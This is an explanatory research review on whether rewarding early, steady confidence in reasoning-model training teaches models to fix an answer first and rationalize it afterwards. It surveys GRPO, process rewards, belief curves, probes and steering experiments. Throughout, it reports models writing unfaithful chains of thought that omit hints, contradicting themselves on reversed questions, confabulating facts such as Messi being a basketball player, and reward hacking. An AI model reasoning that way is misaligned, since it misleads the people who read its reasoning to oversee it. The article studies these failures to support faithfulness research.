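# Do Rewards for Early, Steady Belief Teach Language Models to Decide First and Rationalize Later?

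## Reasoning text, rewards and the question about early decisions

Language models usually write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer questions in mathematics, code or science. Developers improve these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Most scores depend only on the final answer, but some newer methods also score how the model's confidence changes as it reasons. A few of these methods reward the model for becoming confident in an answer early and staying confident. A model could get this reward by picking an answer at the start and then writing text that merely defends it. Whether training has this effect is an open question.

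The chain of thought began as a way of prompting. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a suitable prompt could get large off-the-shelf models to write out intermediate steps without further training. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, from 16% to 47%, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Later models write far more. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical solution at about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for an easy problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics.

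People also read this text to check what a model is doing, which is useful only if the text is related to how the model reached its answer. A correct answer doesn't show that it is. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to grade-school problems often come with invalid reasoning, more so on harder problems. The models in that study were not monitored and had no incentive to hide anything.

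### One GRPO update, with numbers

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The best-known example is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model that learned from problems a program can check. The model had to give mathematical answers in a set format, so that a rule could compare them with the known solutions, and its code had to pass test cases. It also received a reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but no reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

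DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a made-up example, the question is what 12 pens cost if a pack of 3 costs 2 dollars. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
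|---|---|---|
| 12 pens make 4 packs. 4 × 2 = 8. | 1 | +1 |
| 12 − 4 = 8. So they cost 8 dollars. | 1 | +1 |
| 12 pens make 4 packs. 4 × 2 = 6. | 0 | −1 |
| A pen costs 2 dollars. 12 × 2 = 24. | 0 | −1 |

The last column holds the advantage, which is the number that actually drives the update. For answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ it is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

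Here the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a correct answer gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets −1. The update makes every token of the first two answers a little more likely and every token of the last two a little less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and a penalty discourages too much drift from a reference copy of the model.

An answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. If only one of the four had been right, it would have received +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. If all four had been right, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

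### Why developers want to score the steps

The second answer in the table subtracts 4 from 12 for no reason and reaches 8 by luck, yet it gets the same reward as the first. The third gets the hard first step right but then makes a multiplication error, and the update makes both steps less likely. This is the credit assignment problem, in which a single score at the end doesn't show which steps helped. Zhang calls the equal treatment of all tokens a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter solutions. The approximation gets cruder as solutions get longer, and DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025 problems, all sharing one score. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, is motivated by the same problem. So is *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that must gather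 evidence before they answer. Under an outcome reward, a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the evidence supports.

A process reward depends on the steps of the reasoning, alone or together with the outcome. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that uses one. In the pens example, suppose a grader gives each step a 1 until the first mistake and a 0 from there on. The four answers, at two steps each, then score 1 and 1, 0 and 0, 1 and 0, 0 and 0. The algorithm normalizes all eight scores together, and each token receives the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end. The opening step of the lucky guess now gets about −1.5 instead of +1. The sensible opening of the third answer gets about +0.5, and the mistake after it about −0.8. In DeepSeek's comparison, training on step scores worked better than training on answer scores.

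How much this helps depends on what one measures. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first broad comparison, on GSM8K. The two approaches got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, but they differed in the reasoning behind the correct ones. Among models that reinforcement learning had trained directly on final answers, the best made at least one reasoning mistake in 12.4% of its correct solutions, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. This gap is uncertain, partly because the 12.4% figure falls to 2.1% if both human raters had to spot the mistake and rises to 22.8% if only one did. The process-based model had also trained on human-written solutions, while the other model had not.

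A program that compares final answers can't grade individual steps, though. The usual tool for that is a process reward model, a second model that learns from labeled examples to predict whether each step is correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on 800,000 human labels, which marked steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution from a large set of candidates 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The researchers used it only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. They also report that the high cost of human feedback kept them from running some comparisons at full scale.

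Steps can also be labeled with little or no human work. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, divide these methods into automated ones, such as formal proof checkers or search procedures that look for the first error, and mixed ones that start from a few human labels and expand them by machine. A common automated method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, object that this takes a lot of computation and that the result can fail to match whether the step itself was correct. Some wrong steps are easy to recover from, so they can still score well.

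There is also the risk of reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for using no learned reward model of either kind on its reasoning tasks. A step-by-step signal that needs no labels and no second model is therefore appealing, and the probabilities of the model being trained look like a source of one.

### The belief curve

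A belief curve is the probability the model gives to a particular answer, measured at successive points in its reasoning. To get one, researchers typically cut the reasoning off partway and make the model answer at once. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, do something close to this after every step. They append a phrase like "So the final answer is" and compute the probability the model then gives to the known correct answer. That makes theirs a curve of *correct-answer belief*. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, stop at eleven evenly spaced points, have the model answer several times at each, and record how often it gives the answer it will eventually settle on. That is *own-answer belief*, and it exists whether or not the final answer is right. (When they train models, they switch to the correct answer.)

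The invented numbers below show how the curves can differ. The questions are all different, because a model has only one set of beliefs about a given question before any reasoning.

| Answer tracked | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, final answer (correct) | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Question 2, final answer (correct) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
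| Question 3, final answer (wrong) | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Question 3, correct answer | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On question 1, the model starts out unsure and its belief rises as it works, much as in an example from Gai and colleagues where it rises from 12% to 99%. On questions 2 and 3, the model has nearly settled on an answer before it starts writing. It is right on one and wrong on the other, but the two own-answer curves look almost the same, so a reward computed from own-answer belief alone would be almost the same for both.

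### The argument in four premises

The case against rewarding early, steady belief runs as follows.

1. Some process rewards pay more when the model fixes its answer early.
2. A model can fix its answer early without reasoning any better.
3. Training finds the routes that do this.
4. The text written afterwards then justifies the answer and does not determine it.

If all four hold, the reward teaches the model to decide first and rationalize later. They need different kinds of evidence, and the argument fails if any one of them is false.

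The first mostly requires reading formulas. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents the clearest candidate, a method called CoVo that rewards reasoning whose intermediate states favor the model's own final answer and settle early. The second needs only an example of such a shortcut, though a shortcut that is possible in theory may never occur in practice.

The third premise is about training, and the GRPO arithmetic bears on it directly. The algorithm can reinforce only what the model samples, so early commitment can't spread unless some sampled answers commit early. Once some do, a small bonus can have a large effect. Suppose all four answers to a question are correct, so the outcome reward can't separate them, and a belief-based bonus adds 0.03 to one answer and 0.01 to each of the others. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.73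 and −0.58, the same as if one answer had been right and three wrong. This result is calculated from the formula rather than observed in an experiment, and it holds only when the bonus is added before the division. Yoon and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that omits the division, and Gai and colleagues add their belief term after it.

The fourth premise is about cause and effect, and it is probably the hardest to establish. A model might lean heavily toward an answer from the start and still change its mind if the working turned up a mistake. In that case the text would serve as a check, even if the belief curve looked flat. Gai and colleagues take a stronger view of early commitment, which they call "premature confidence". They mean that a model settles on its answer near the start and spends the rest of the text defending it. But their account of how training strengthens this habit concerns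 rewards for correct answers alone, so applying it to rewards for early belief is a further inference.

The main rival view is that early convergence may simply be a sign of competent reasoning. Someone who knows the subject often sees the answer quickly and stays with it. Zhang and colleagues built CoVo on a similar observation about mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Correct solutions approached their final answer in the early to middle stages and stayed there, while wrong ones fluctuated and converged late. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the view some indirect support in *Reasoning Theater*. On questions that mainly test recall, they could read two large models' final answers from the models' internal activity almost from the start, but on graduate-level science questions they could do so only gradually. Within one family of models, the answer tended to be readable earlier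 in the larger ones. These findings fit a model that commits early because it already knows the answer. Knowing the answer early doesn't make the remaining text useful, though, and Boppana and colleagues call much of that text performative on the easier questions.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) argues that an answer that can be decoded early may not be a decision. The study also looked for the early signal in a smaller reasoning model and mostly failed to find it. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, its decoder identified the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. One of the controls in this part of the study failed, so the result is weak evidence against the findings from larger models.

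The finding behind CoVo seems to conflict with Gai and colleagues' report that early commitment goes with *worse* reasoning. On a set of commonsense questions, answers with early commitment contained 0.47 logical flaws on average, compared with 0.17 where belief grew gradually. On graduate-level science questions, the relative difference was much smaller, 2.78 against 2.50. But Zhang and colleagues measured whether the final answer was right, while Gai and colleagues measured whether the text leading up to it was sound. A model that often settles early on the right answer but argues for it badly would produce both results. Both groups also studied models that had not yet been rewarded for converging early. Under a reward for own-answer belief, a model can score the same whether it settles early on an answer it reliably gets right or on a guess.

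## What deciding first and rationalizing mean

Early commitment and rationalization are easy to confuse. *Early commitment* means that a model settles on its final answer well before its reasoning ends, so its belief in that answer becomes high early and stays high. The belief may still be open to change. *Rationalization* is reasoning text that defends an already fixed answer without helping to determine it.

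Deciding first and rationalizing can each occur without the other. Suppose a model has to decide whether 223 is prime and leans heavily toward yes from the first word. It then tries to divide 223 by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, finds that none divides it evenly, and answers yes. The model committed early, but the divisions were a real test. If the number had been 221, which is 13 × 17, dividing by 13 would have shown that the same hunch was wrong. A model can also rationalize without committing early, if it works on a long problem undecided, settles on an answer four-fifths of the way through, and fills the rest with arguments that would have favored that answer whether or not it was right.

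The usual term, *post-hoc reasoning*, often covers both deciding first and rationalizing. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), used it for reasoning that a model produces after its conclusion is already guaranteed. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), used it for text that was entirely unnecessary because the model had its answer before or soon after it started writing and worked backward. Using one term for both here would assume an answer to the question of whether rewarding the timing of a decision also changes what the text does.

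### Would the answer have changed?

The two notions differ in whether the answer would have changed if the later reasoning had come out differently. If it would have, that reasoning was helping to determine the answer, however early the model favored it. Otherwise, the later reasoning was rationalization or padding.

"Differently" should mean in a way the model might really have continued. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) use a suitable method in *Thought Branches*. They cut a chain of thought after a chosen sentence, have the model write the rest again, often 100 times, and look at the spread of answers.

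The spread alone is not enough, though. Suppose two models both favor answer B a tenth of the way in. For each model, 95 of 100 fresh continuations find no error and end in B, while the other five find one. One model changes its answer in all five cases, and the other keeps B. Their resampled belief in B is 95% and 100%, so their curves would look almost equally flat on a plot, even though only the first model's answer depends on whether it finds an error. Detecting this difference requires comparing the answers after continuations that find an error with the answers after those that don't. Even this comparison can mislead, because a model that was already moving away from B might write about errors for that reason. The strictest test is to change the text from outside and keep everything else the same.

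It is more common to remove the text altogether. Liu and colleagues do this with a measure called Necessity. It compares *p*, the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, with *p*₀, the probability of the same answer when an instruction forbids any reasoning:

Necessity = (log *p* − log *p*₀) / −(log *p* + log *p*₀)

If reasoning raises the probability of the answer from 1% to 90%, Necessity is 0.96. If reasoning doesn't change the probability, Necessity is zero. The logarithms make the measure very sensitive near certainty, so a rise from 90% to 99% gives 0.83, although the model had nearly settled on the answer before reasoning. A low score also doesn't show that the model ignored the reasoning it wrote. The model with the prime number could have answered yes without dividing anything, but it would still have changed its answer if 7 had divided the number evenly.

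Liu and colleagues created a known case of post-hoc reasoning by training a model to write out the usual working for problems whose prompts already contained the correct answer. That working can't have been the source of the answer. This training doesn't show whether the model would have kept the given answer if its working had led to a different one.

### Unfaithful text, biased text and redundant checks

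Reasoning is *unfaithful* when it misreports what drove the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) gave an early demonstration by reordering the options in the sample questions so that the right answer always had the same letter. This influenced what models answered, and their explanations could misrepresent why they chose those answers.

A model can also be unfaithful about an influence that works gradually. Macar and colleagues took 40 exam questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then put longer and longer pieces of it into a prompt without the hint. The share of continuations ending in the hinted answer usually rose bit by bit, with no single sentence responsible.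 So the text left out the hint but could still lead a model that had never seen the hint to the same wrong answer. The test measures only how the text affects a model without the hint, so it doesn't show that the hinted model was undecided at the start.

Readers often can't tell from the text alone which of these happened. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, compare a model's answers with and without a hint. They call a response *motivated* if the hint made the model switch to the hinted option, *resistant* if the model kept its original answer, and *aligned* if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. Motivated and aligned responses can read alike, since both argue for the same option and neither has to mention the hint. Classifiers that used only the models' internal activity before any reasoning predicted motivated responses about as well as GPT-5-nano,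 a small language model, did from the full text. But "motivated" means only that the hint changed the answer. The hint could have settled the answer at once or influenced the reasoning along the way.

A text can leave something out without misreporting. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) that a text that doesn't mention the hint may just be incomplete, because a short narrative can't include everything that went into a computation. In some models, more than half of the texts flagged for such omissions counted as faithful under other measures.

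*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief. It comes in degrees. A biased model may still change its answer when the reasoning against that answer is strong enough, so the text it writes can still have some influence on the answer.

*Redundant checking* means going over an answer again and confirming it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and looked at everything the models wrote after their first candidate answer. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong, and in most cases under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. That is a small gain for so many tokens, but it doesn't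 show early commitment, because a model may do a lot of real work before its first candidate answer. It doesn't show rationalization either, because when a check finds no error, the text doesn't show whether it could have found one. The few corrections suggest that some of these checks were real.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a model immediately recalls that the capital of Australia is Canberra, gives that answer, and then explains that the city was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. By the definition above, the explanation is rationalization, because the model committed early and the explanation had no part in the answer. Nothing is wrong with that here, since the explanation is true and would be unfaithful only if the model claimed to have worked out the answer from the two cities' rivalry.

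A correct hunch that passes a real check, like the one about 223, is early commitment without rationalization. Its belief curve can look just like the one for Canberra.

Even when a model defends a wrong hunch with invented facts, it may not be rationalizing. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) altered a model's internal activity to push it toward the wrong answer on a sports question. The model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. It may have settled on the answer first and made up a fact to fit. Or the push may have corrupted its knowledge of Messi, and it then reasoned correctly from a false belief, in which case the text did help determine the answer. Replacing the false sentence with a true one would help distinguish these explanations. If the answer stayed wrong, the invented fact was not what determined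 it.

A model may also write reasoning that points to D and then answer A. In that case the model doesn't follow its text, but the text isn't rationalization, since it doesn't defend A. The mismatch doesn't prove early commitment either, because the model could have slipped at the very end. Gai and colleagues expect such mismatches when a model fixes its answer in advance, and the belief curve in one of their examples is consistent with that. From the start, at least 92% of the sampled answers agreed with the final one, A. But the example may not be a mismatch. The question asks which idea a man named James might *not* like, and the model reasons that he would probably favor D, which is a reason to reject D and fits the answer A.

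### The study of pre-committed answers

Cox and colleagues tested whether models have an answer before they write any reasoning, and whether that early answer affects their final one. They used five fairly small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:".

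At that final colon, the researchers recorded each model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. For each task they took 500 training questions, averaged the activations for those the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted one average from the other:

**w** = **μ**(yes) − **μ**(no)

The result is a direction in activation space that serves as a probe, a simple classifier that extracts information from a model's internal state. The researchers then scored another 500 questions by how closely the model's activations pointed in this direction. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen yes question scores higher than a randomly chosen no question. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

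The table shows the range across the five models. Its last two columns come from separate tests on 50 correctly answered questions per model and task. In one, the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it.

| Task | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, misleading reasoning |
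|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logic. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out logic answers in the text. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning raised accuracy about as much on sports (an average of 9.4 percentage points) as on logic (9.7), and the sports probes did much better.

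Here too, an answer that can be decoded early may not be a decision. One anachronism question describes a man speaking into his iPhone at Iwo Jima. Activations that reflect this anachronism would predict the answer whether or not the model had settled on it. Cox and colleagues think the probes pick up general concepts, such as implausibility, rather than a stored message like "my answer is A".

The anachronism results are also the best evidence for distinguishing early commitment from rationalization. Models in those tests rarely needed their reasoning, but when it was misleading, they followed it more often than not. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed before the reasoning "but held defeasibly", meaning later text can still overturn them. However, the misleading text came from outside the model, and a model reasoning on its own might rarely write anything that would change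 its answer.

To find out whether the probe direction affects the answer, the researchers used *steering*. They added a multiple of **w** to the activations at every token the model wrote, starting from questions it had answered correctly and pushing toward the wrong answer. They raised the multiple in steps of 2, up to 20 at most, and many runs ended sooner because the responses became unreadable. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to **w**. They needed this control because a hard enough push in any direction can break a model, and a broken model that guesses between yes and no will change its answer half the time. The control did change many answers, leveling off at around 50%. Steering along **w** changed more, and the gap was widest in the largest model of each family. (The control ran on only 50 random questions, including some that the model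 had originally gotten wrong, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.)

An earlier version of the study, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that steering flipped answers in over 50% of cases. The later version reports only that steering often flipped answers, and that flip rates were well above the control for most model-task pairs. Since guessing alone can produce a rate of 50%, the comparison with the control is more informative than the earlier figure.

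When a model's answer flipped, GPT-5-mini then judged whether the premises it had written were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. The researchers use *confabulation* for false premises that support the answer, as with Messi, and *non-entailment* for true premises that don't support it. In one case of non-entailment, a model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were. The researchers use *hallucination* for false premises that don't support the answer. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, the judge found 108 hallucinations, 47 confabulations, 40 non-entailments and 5 cases of sound reasoning. On a second run it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

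Of these, only confabulation looks like competent rationalization, and it made up less than a quarter of the sample. More than half of the texts were incoherent, and incoherence became more common as the steering got stronger, which suggests that steering did some general damage to the models. Steering also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so some flips may have come from changing the answer directly rather than from changing an earlier decision. Cox and colleagues do not resolve this.

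The findings may not carry over to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the models most relevant to rewards. Cox and colleagues tested one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had barely more effect than the control. The researchers suspect that such models rely more on the text they generate.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got a different result with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. Before any reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9. Steering at the strongest setting changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. Steering along an unrelated direction changed none. The researchers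 left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests because its architecture requires a different technique, so the failure to steer that model may be partly technical.

Esakkiraja and colleagues also found that the text often contained made-up support for the new decision. When a user asked for a song and the only tool was a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. Under steering toward tool use, it generated reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. Steering did not change many other decisions. Without steering, the decision that a probe read before the reasoning matched the final one more than 80% of the time, so some decisions may have changed during the reasoning.

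### The same answer to opposite questions

Steering disturbs a model artificially, and in most hint experiments the researchers introduce the bias. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization on plainly worded questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where answering yes to both or no to both is a contradiction. Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 answered each question ten times.

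One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

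The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean toward yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of that type. And the version it did worse on had to be the one where the correct answer went against this lean. By that standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%. The rates depend a good deal on how strictly the researchers filtered out ambiguous questions. In earlier versions of the study, with weaker filtering, they ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%.

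A contradiction like this might come from faulty recall rather than a decision made in advance. Rewording a question might change which facts the model recalls, and the model might then reason honestly from those facts. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument, so faulty recall could explain some of them. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the errors are selective, with the right value in one version and a wrong one in the other. Recall also can't explain the 18% or so of pairs in which the model kept its facts and changed only its argument, as Gemini did. Probes also detected traces of the lean toward yes or no before the reasoning began.

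They still don't claim to have settled what causes what. A general bias toward answering no is weaker than a decision about one river, and it could work like the professor's hint, influencing the reasoning a little at each step. The study is good evidence of unfaithful text on ordinary questions, but only suggestive evidence of early commitment.

### Strong and weak initial beliefs

If answers can be formed early and still give way, it matters how firmly a model holds them. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took the probabilities a model gave to the options of a multiple-choice question without any reasoning, and computed their entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

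*H* = −(1 / log *n*) Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *n* is the number of options and *p*ᵢ is the probability of option *i*. Low entropy means a strong belief. With four options, *H* is about 0.12 when the probabilities are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and about 0.92 when they are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

The main analysis covered Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When the model's initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning that focused more on the answer it supported and less on why the alternatives were wrong. The reasoning was also more likely to end at the model's original choice. This included questions where the model was confidently wrong at first, and reasoning did little to help on those. These are correlations, and a model that can already answer a question correctly needs less reasoning.

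A second experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. Wan and colleagues gave one model reasoning written by another, choosing cases where the reasoning was sufficient to support an answer different from the reading model's initial one. Readers with strong initial beliefs followed the reasoning 38% to 51% of the time, depending on the models and the set of questions. Readers with weak ones followed it 57% to 83% of the time. Strong beliefs therefore reduced the reasoning's influence, but readers who held them still followed it in a large share of cases.

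When models wrote their own reasoning, they most often gave the same answer with and without it where their beliefs were strong, but they more often failed to follow it where their beliefs were weak. This is likely because a confident model mostly writes reasoning that agrees with its belief, which leaves few chances for its answer to contradict the reasoning.

A reward that strengthens early belief might therefore reduce the influence of the text that follows. But Wan and colleagues compared different questions, not the same model before and after such a reward. A belief inflated by training may be easier or harder to overturn than one based on knowledge of the subject.

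## How to tell when a model has settled on an answer

Wan and colleagues measured each model's belief once, before it wrote any reasoning. To find out when a model settles on an answer, researchers have to measure its belief repeatedly as it reasons. They can interrupt the model and make it answer, or read its internal activity without interrupting it. With either method, a model can appear to have settled on an answer when it hasn't.

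### Early answering

Early answering, the standard way to interrupt a model, comes from Lanham and colleagues. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging only four sentences each. They cut each chain off after every sentence, starting with no sentences, and asked for the single most likely answer. Then they counted how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the complete reasoning, which is a measure of own-answer belief.

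They summarized the results as an *area over the curve*. Here is a made-up example for chains of thought that are four sentences long.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the final one | 40% | 40% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Shortfall from 100%, in points | 60 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

If straight lines join the points, the average shortfalls in the four intervals are 60, 50, 25 and 5 points. Their mean is 35 points, so the area over the curve is 0.35. Lanham and colleagues calculated a score for each length of reasoning and weighted it by how common that length was. If 80% of the samples had four sentences and the other 20% had five sentences and a score of 0.10, the overall score would be 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30. A score near zero means that the model gave nearly the same answers with no reasoning as with all of it.

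The real scores ranged from 0.02 on easy grade-school science to 0.44 on algebra word problems. They were only weakly related to how much reasoning improved accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the score was 0.26, the second highest, and reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

A single score also doesn't show the shape of the curve. A score of 0.35 could mean that the model settled every answer about a third of the way through, or that it had 65% of its answers from the start and reached the rest only at the end.

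High accuracy explains the lowest scores. On the easy science questions, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so the two sets of answers had to agree on at least about 92% of questions, however the model produced them. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) applied the same comparison to three families of open models and raised a similar objection, that agreement may largely reflect accuracy and that larger models may already store the knowledge a chain of thought would spell out. Consistent with this, agreement in Lanham and colleagues' own addition tests was higher on easier sums and for larger models. On this measure, a model will therefore appear to commit early on easy questions, even if it would have noticed an error in its working.

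When a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, the reasoning was unnecessary but may still have influenced the answer. The same is true of a low Necessity score. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, asked four commercial and open models to answer 100 grade-school problems with only a number, then compared these answers with the ones they gave after reasoning. The two matched 46% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 73% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5. Mehta scored each match as unfaithful, but acknowledged that the test measures whether reasoning was needed, not whether it had any influence. Asking for only a number may also make a model process the question differently.

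A second experiment by Lanham and colleagues suggests that reasoning text can influence a model's answer even when the model doesn't need it. They had another model insert a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, then had the assistant continue. The mistakes tended to change more answers than leaving out text did. The area over the curve was higher than for early answering on all eight sets of questions, and on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, it was 0.21 compared with 0.12. However, the assistant didn't make these mistakes itself.

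### When a forced answer is a placeholder

A model forced to answer in the middle of a calculation may give an answer it hasn't settled on. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this on two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They saved one complete solution per problem and run, so that interruptions could not alter the reasoning, and then used two different wordings to ask for an answer at many points along it. In the first tenth of a solution, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, even though they followed identical text. In the final third, the answers differed 16% of the time. Both wordings produced correct answers about equally often, so neither was simply worse.

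Even when a model gives the same answer at several checks in a row, it may not have settled on it. On one competition problem, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs answered 37 at ten checks in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. In 736 of its 1,500 solutions, the checks at some point agreed on an answer that the model later abandoned. Its final answer was correct in 84.2% of those cases.

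Two annotators also labeled 134 cases in which the checks had agreed on a wrong answer. They judged that the model had settled on that answer in 24.6% of cases and had not settled on any answer in 56.7%. The rest were artifacts of the answer format. These labels cover one model on one set of problems, with a tight length limit.

An own-answer belief curve compares each early answer with the final one, so a placeholder that the model later drops makes it look less committed. The same placeholder makes the model look more committed if a method checks only whether recent answers agree with each other. The model's confidence seems to be a better guide than agreement. Mo and colleagues also tested DEER, a method that stops the reasoning when the model is confident in a trial answer at a natural break. DEER used 28% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, while the best agreement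 rule lowered accuracy by 6.0 points for the same saving.

### Reading the answer from internal activity

Probes can follow a model's belief through its reasoning without interrupting the reasoning. Researchers record the model's activations at many points in finished responses and train a probe to predict the final answer from them.

The probes that Cox and colleagues built, and later used for steering, read one fixed token just before the reasoning began. That approach works poorly in the middle of a long chain of thought. When Boppana and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on single tokens of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it predicted the final choice among four options only 31.85% of the time, close to chance. An *attention probe*, which can combine information from all the tokens so far, managed 87.98%. It computes

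**z** = *W*ᵥ**H** · softmax(*W*_q**H**)

Here **H** contains the activations for every token up to the current point. The softmax term gives the tokens weights that sum to 1, and *W*ᵥ turns the weighted mixture into one score per answer option. Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on randomly shortened responses so that it would work at any point in a response. A probe of the same kind trained on random labels scored only 28.24%, which suggests that the original probe was reading information from the model rather than solving the questions itself.

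The linear probe's failure is a reminder that a probe can miss information that is present. A successful probe can also mislead, because it is trained to predict the final answer even from points where the model favored a different one. It learns whatever predicts that answer, which could be a decision, a feature of the question, or just the next few words.

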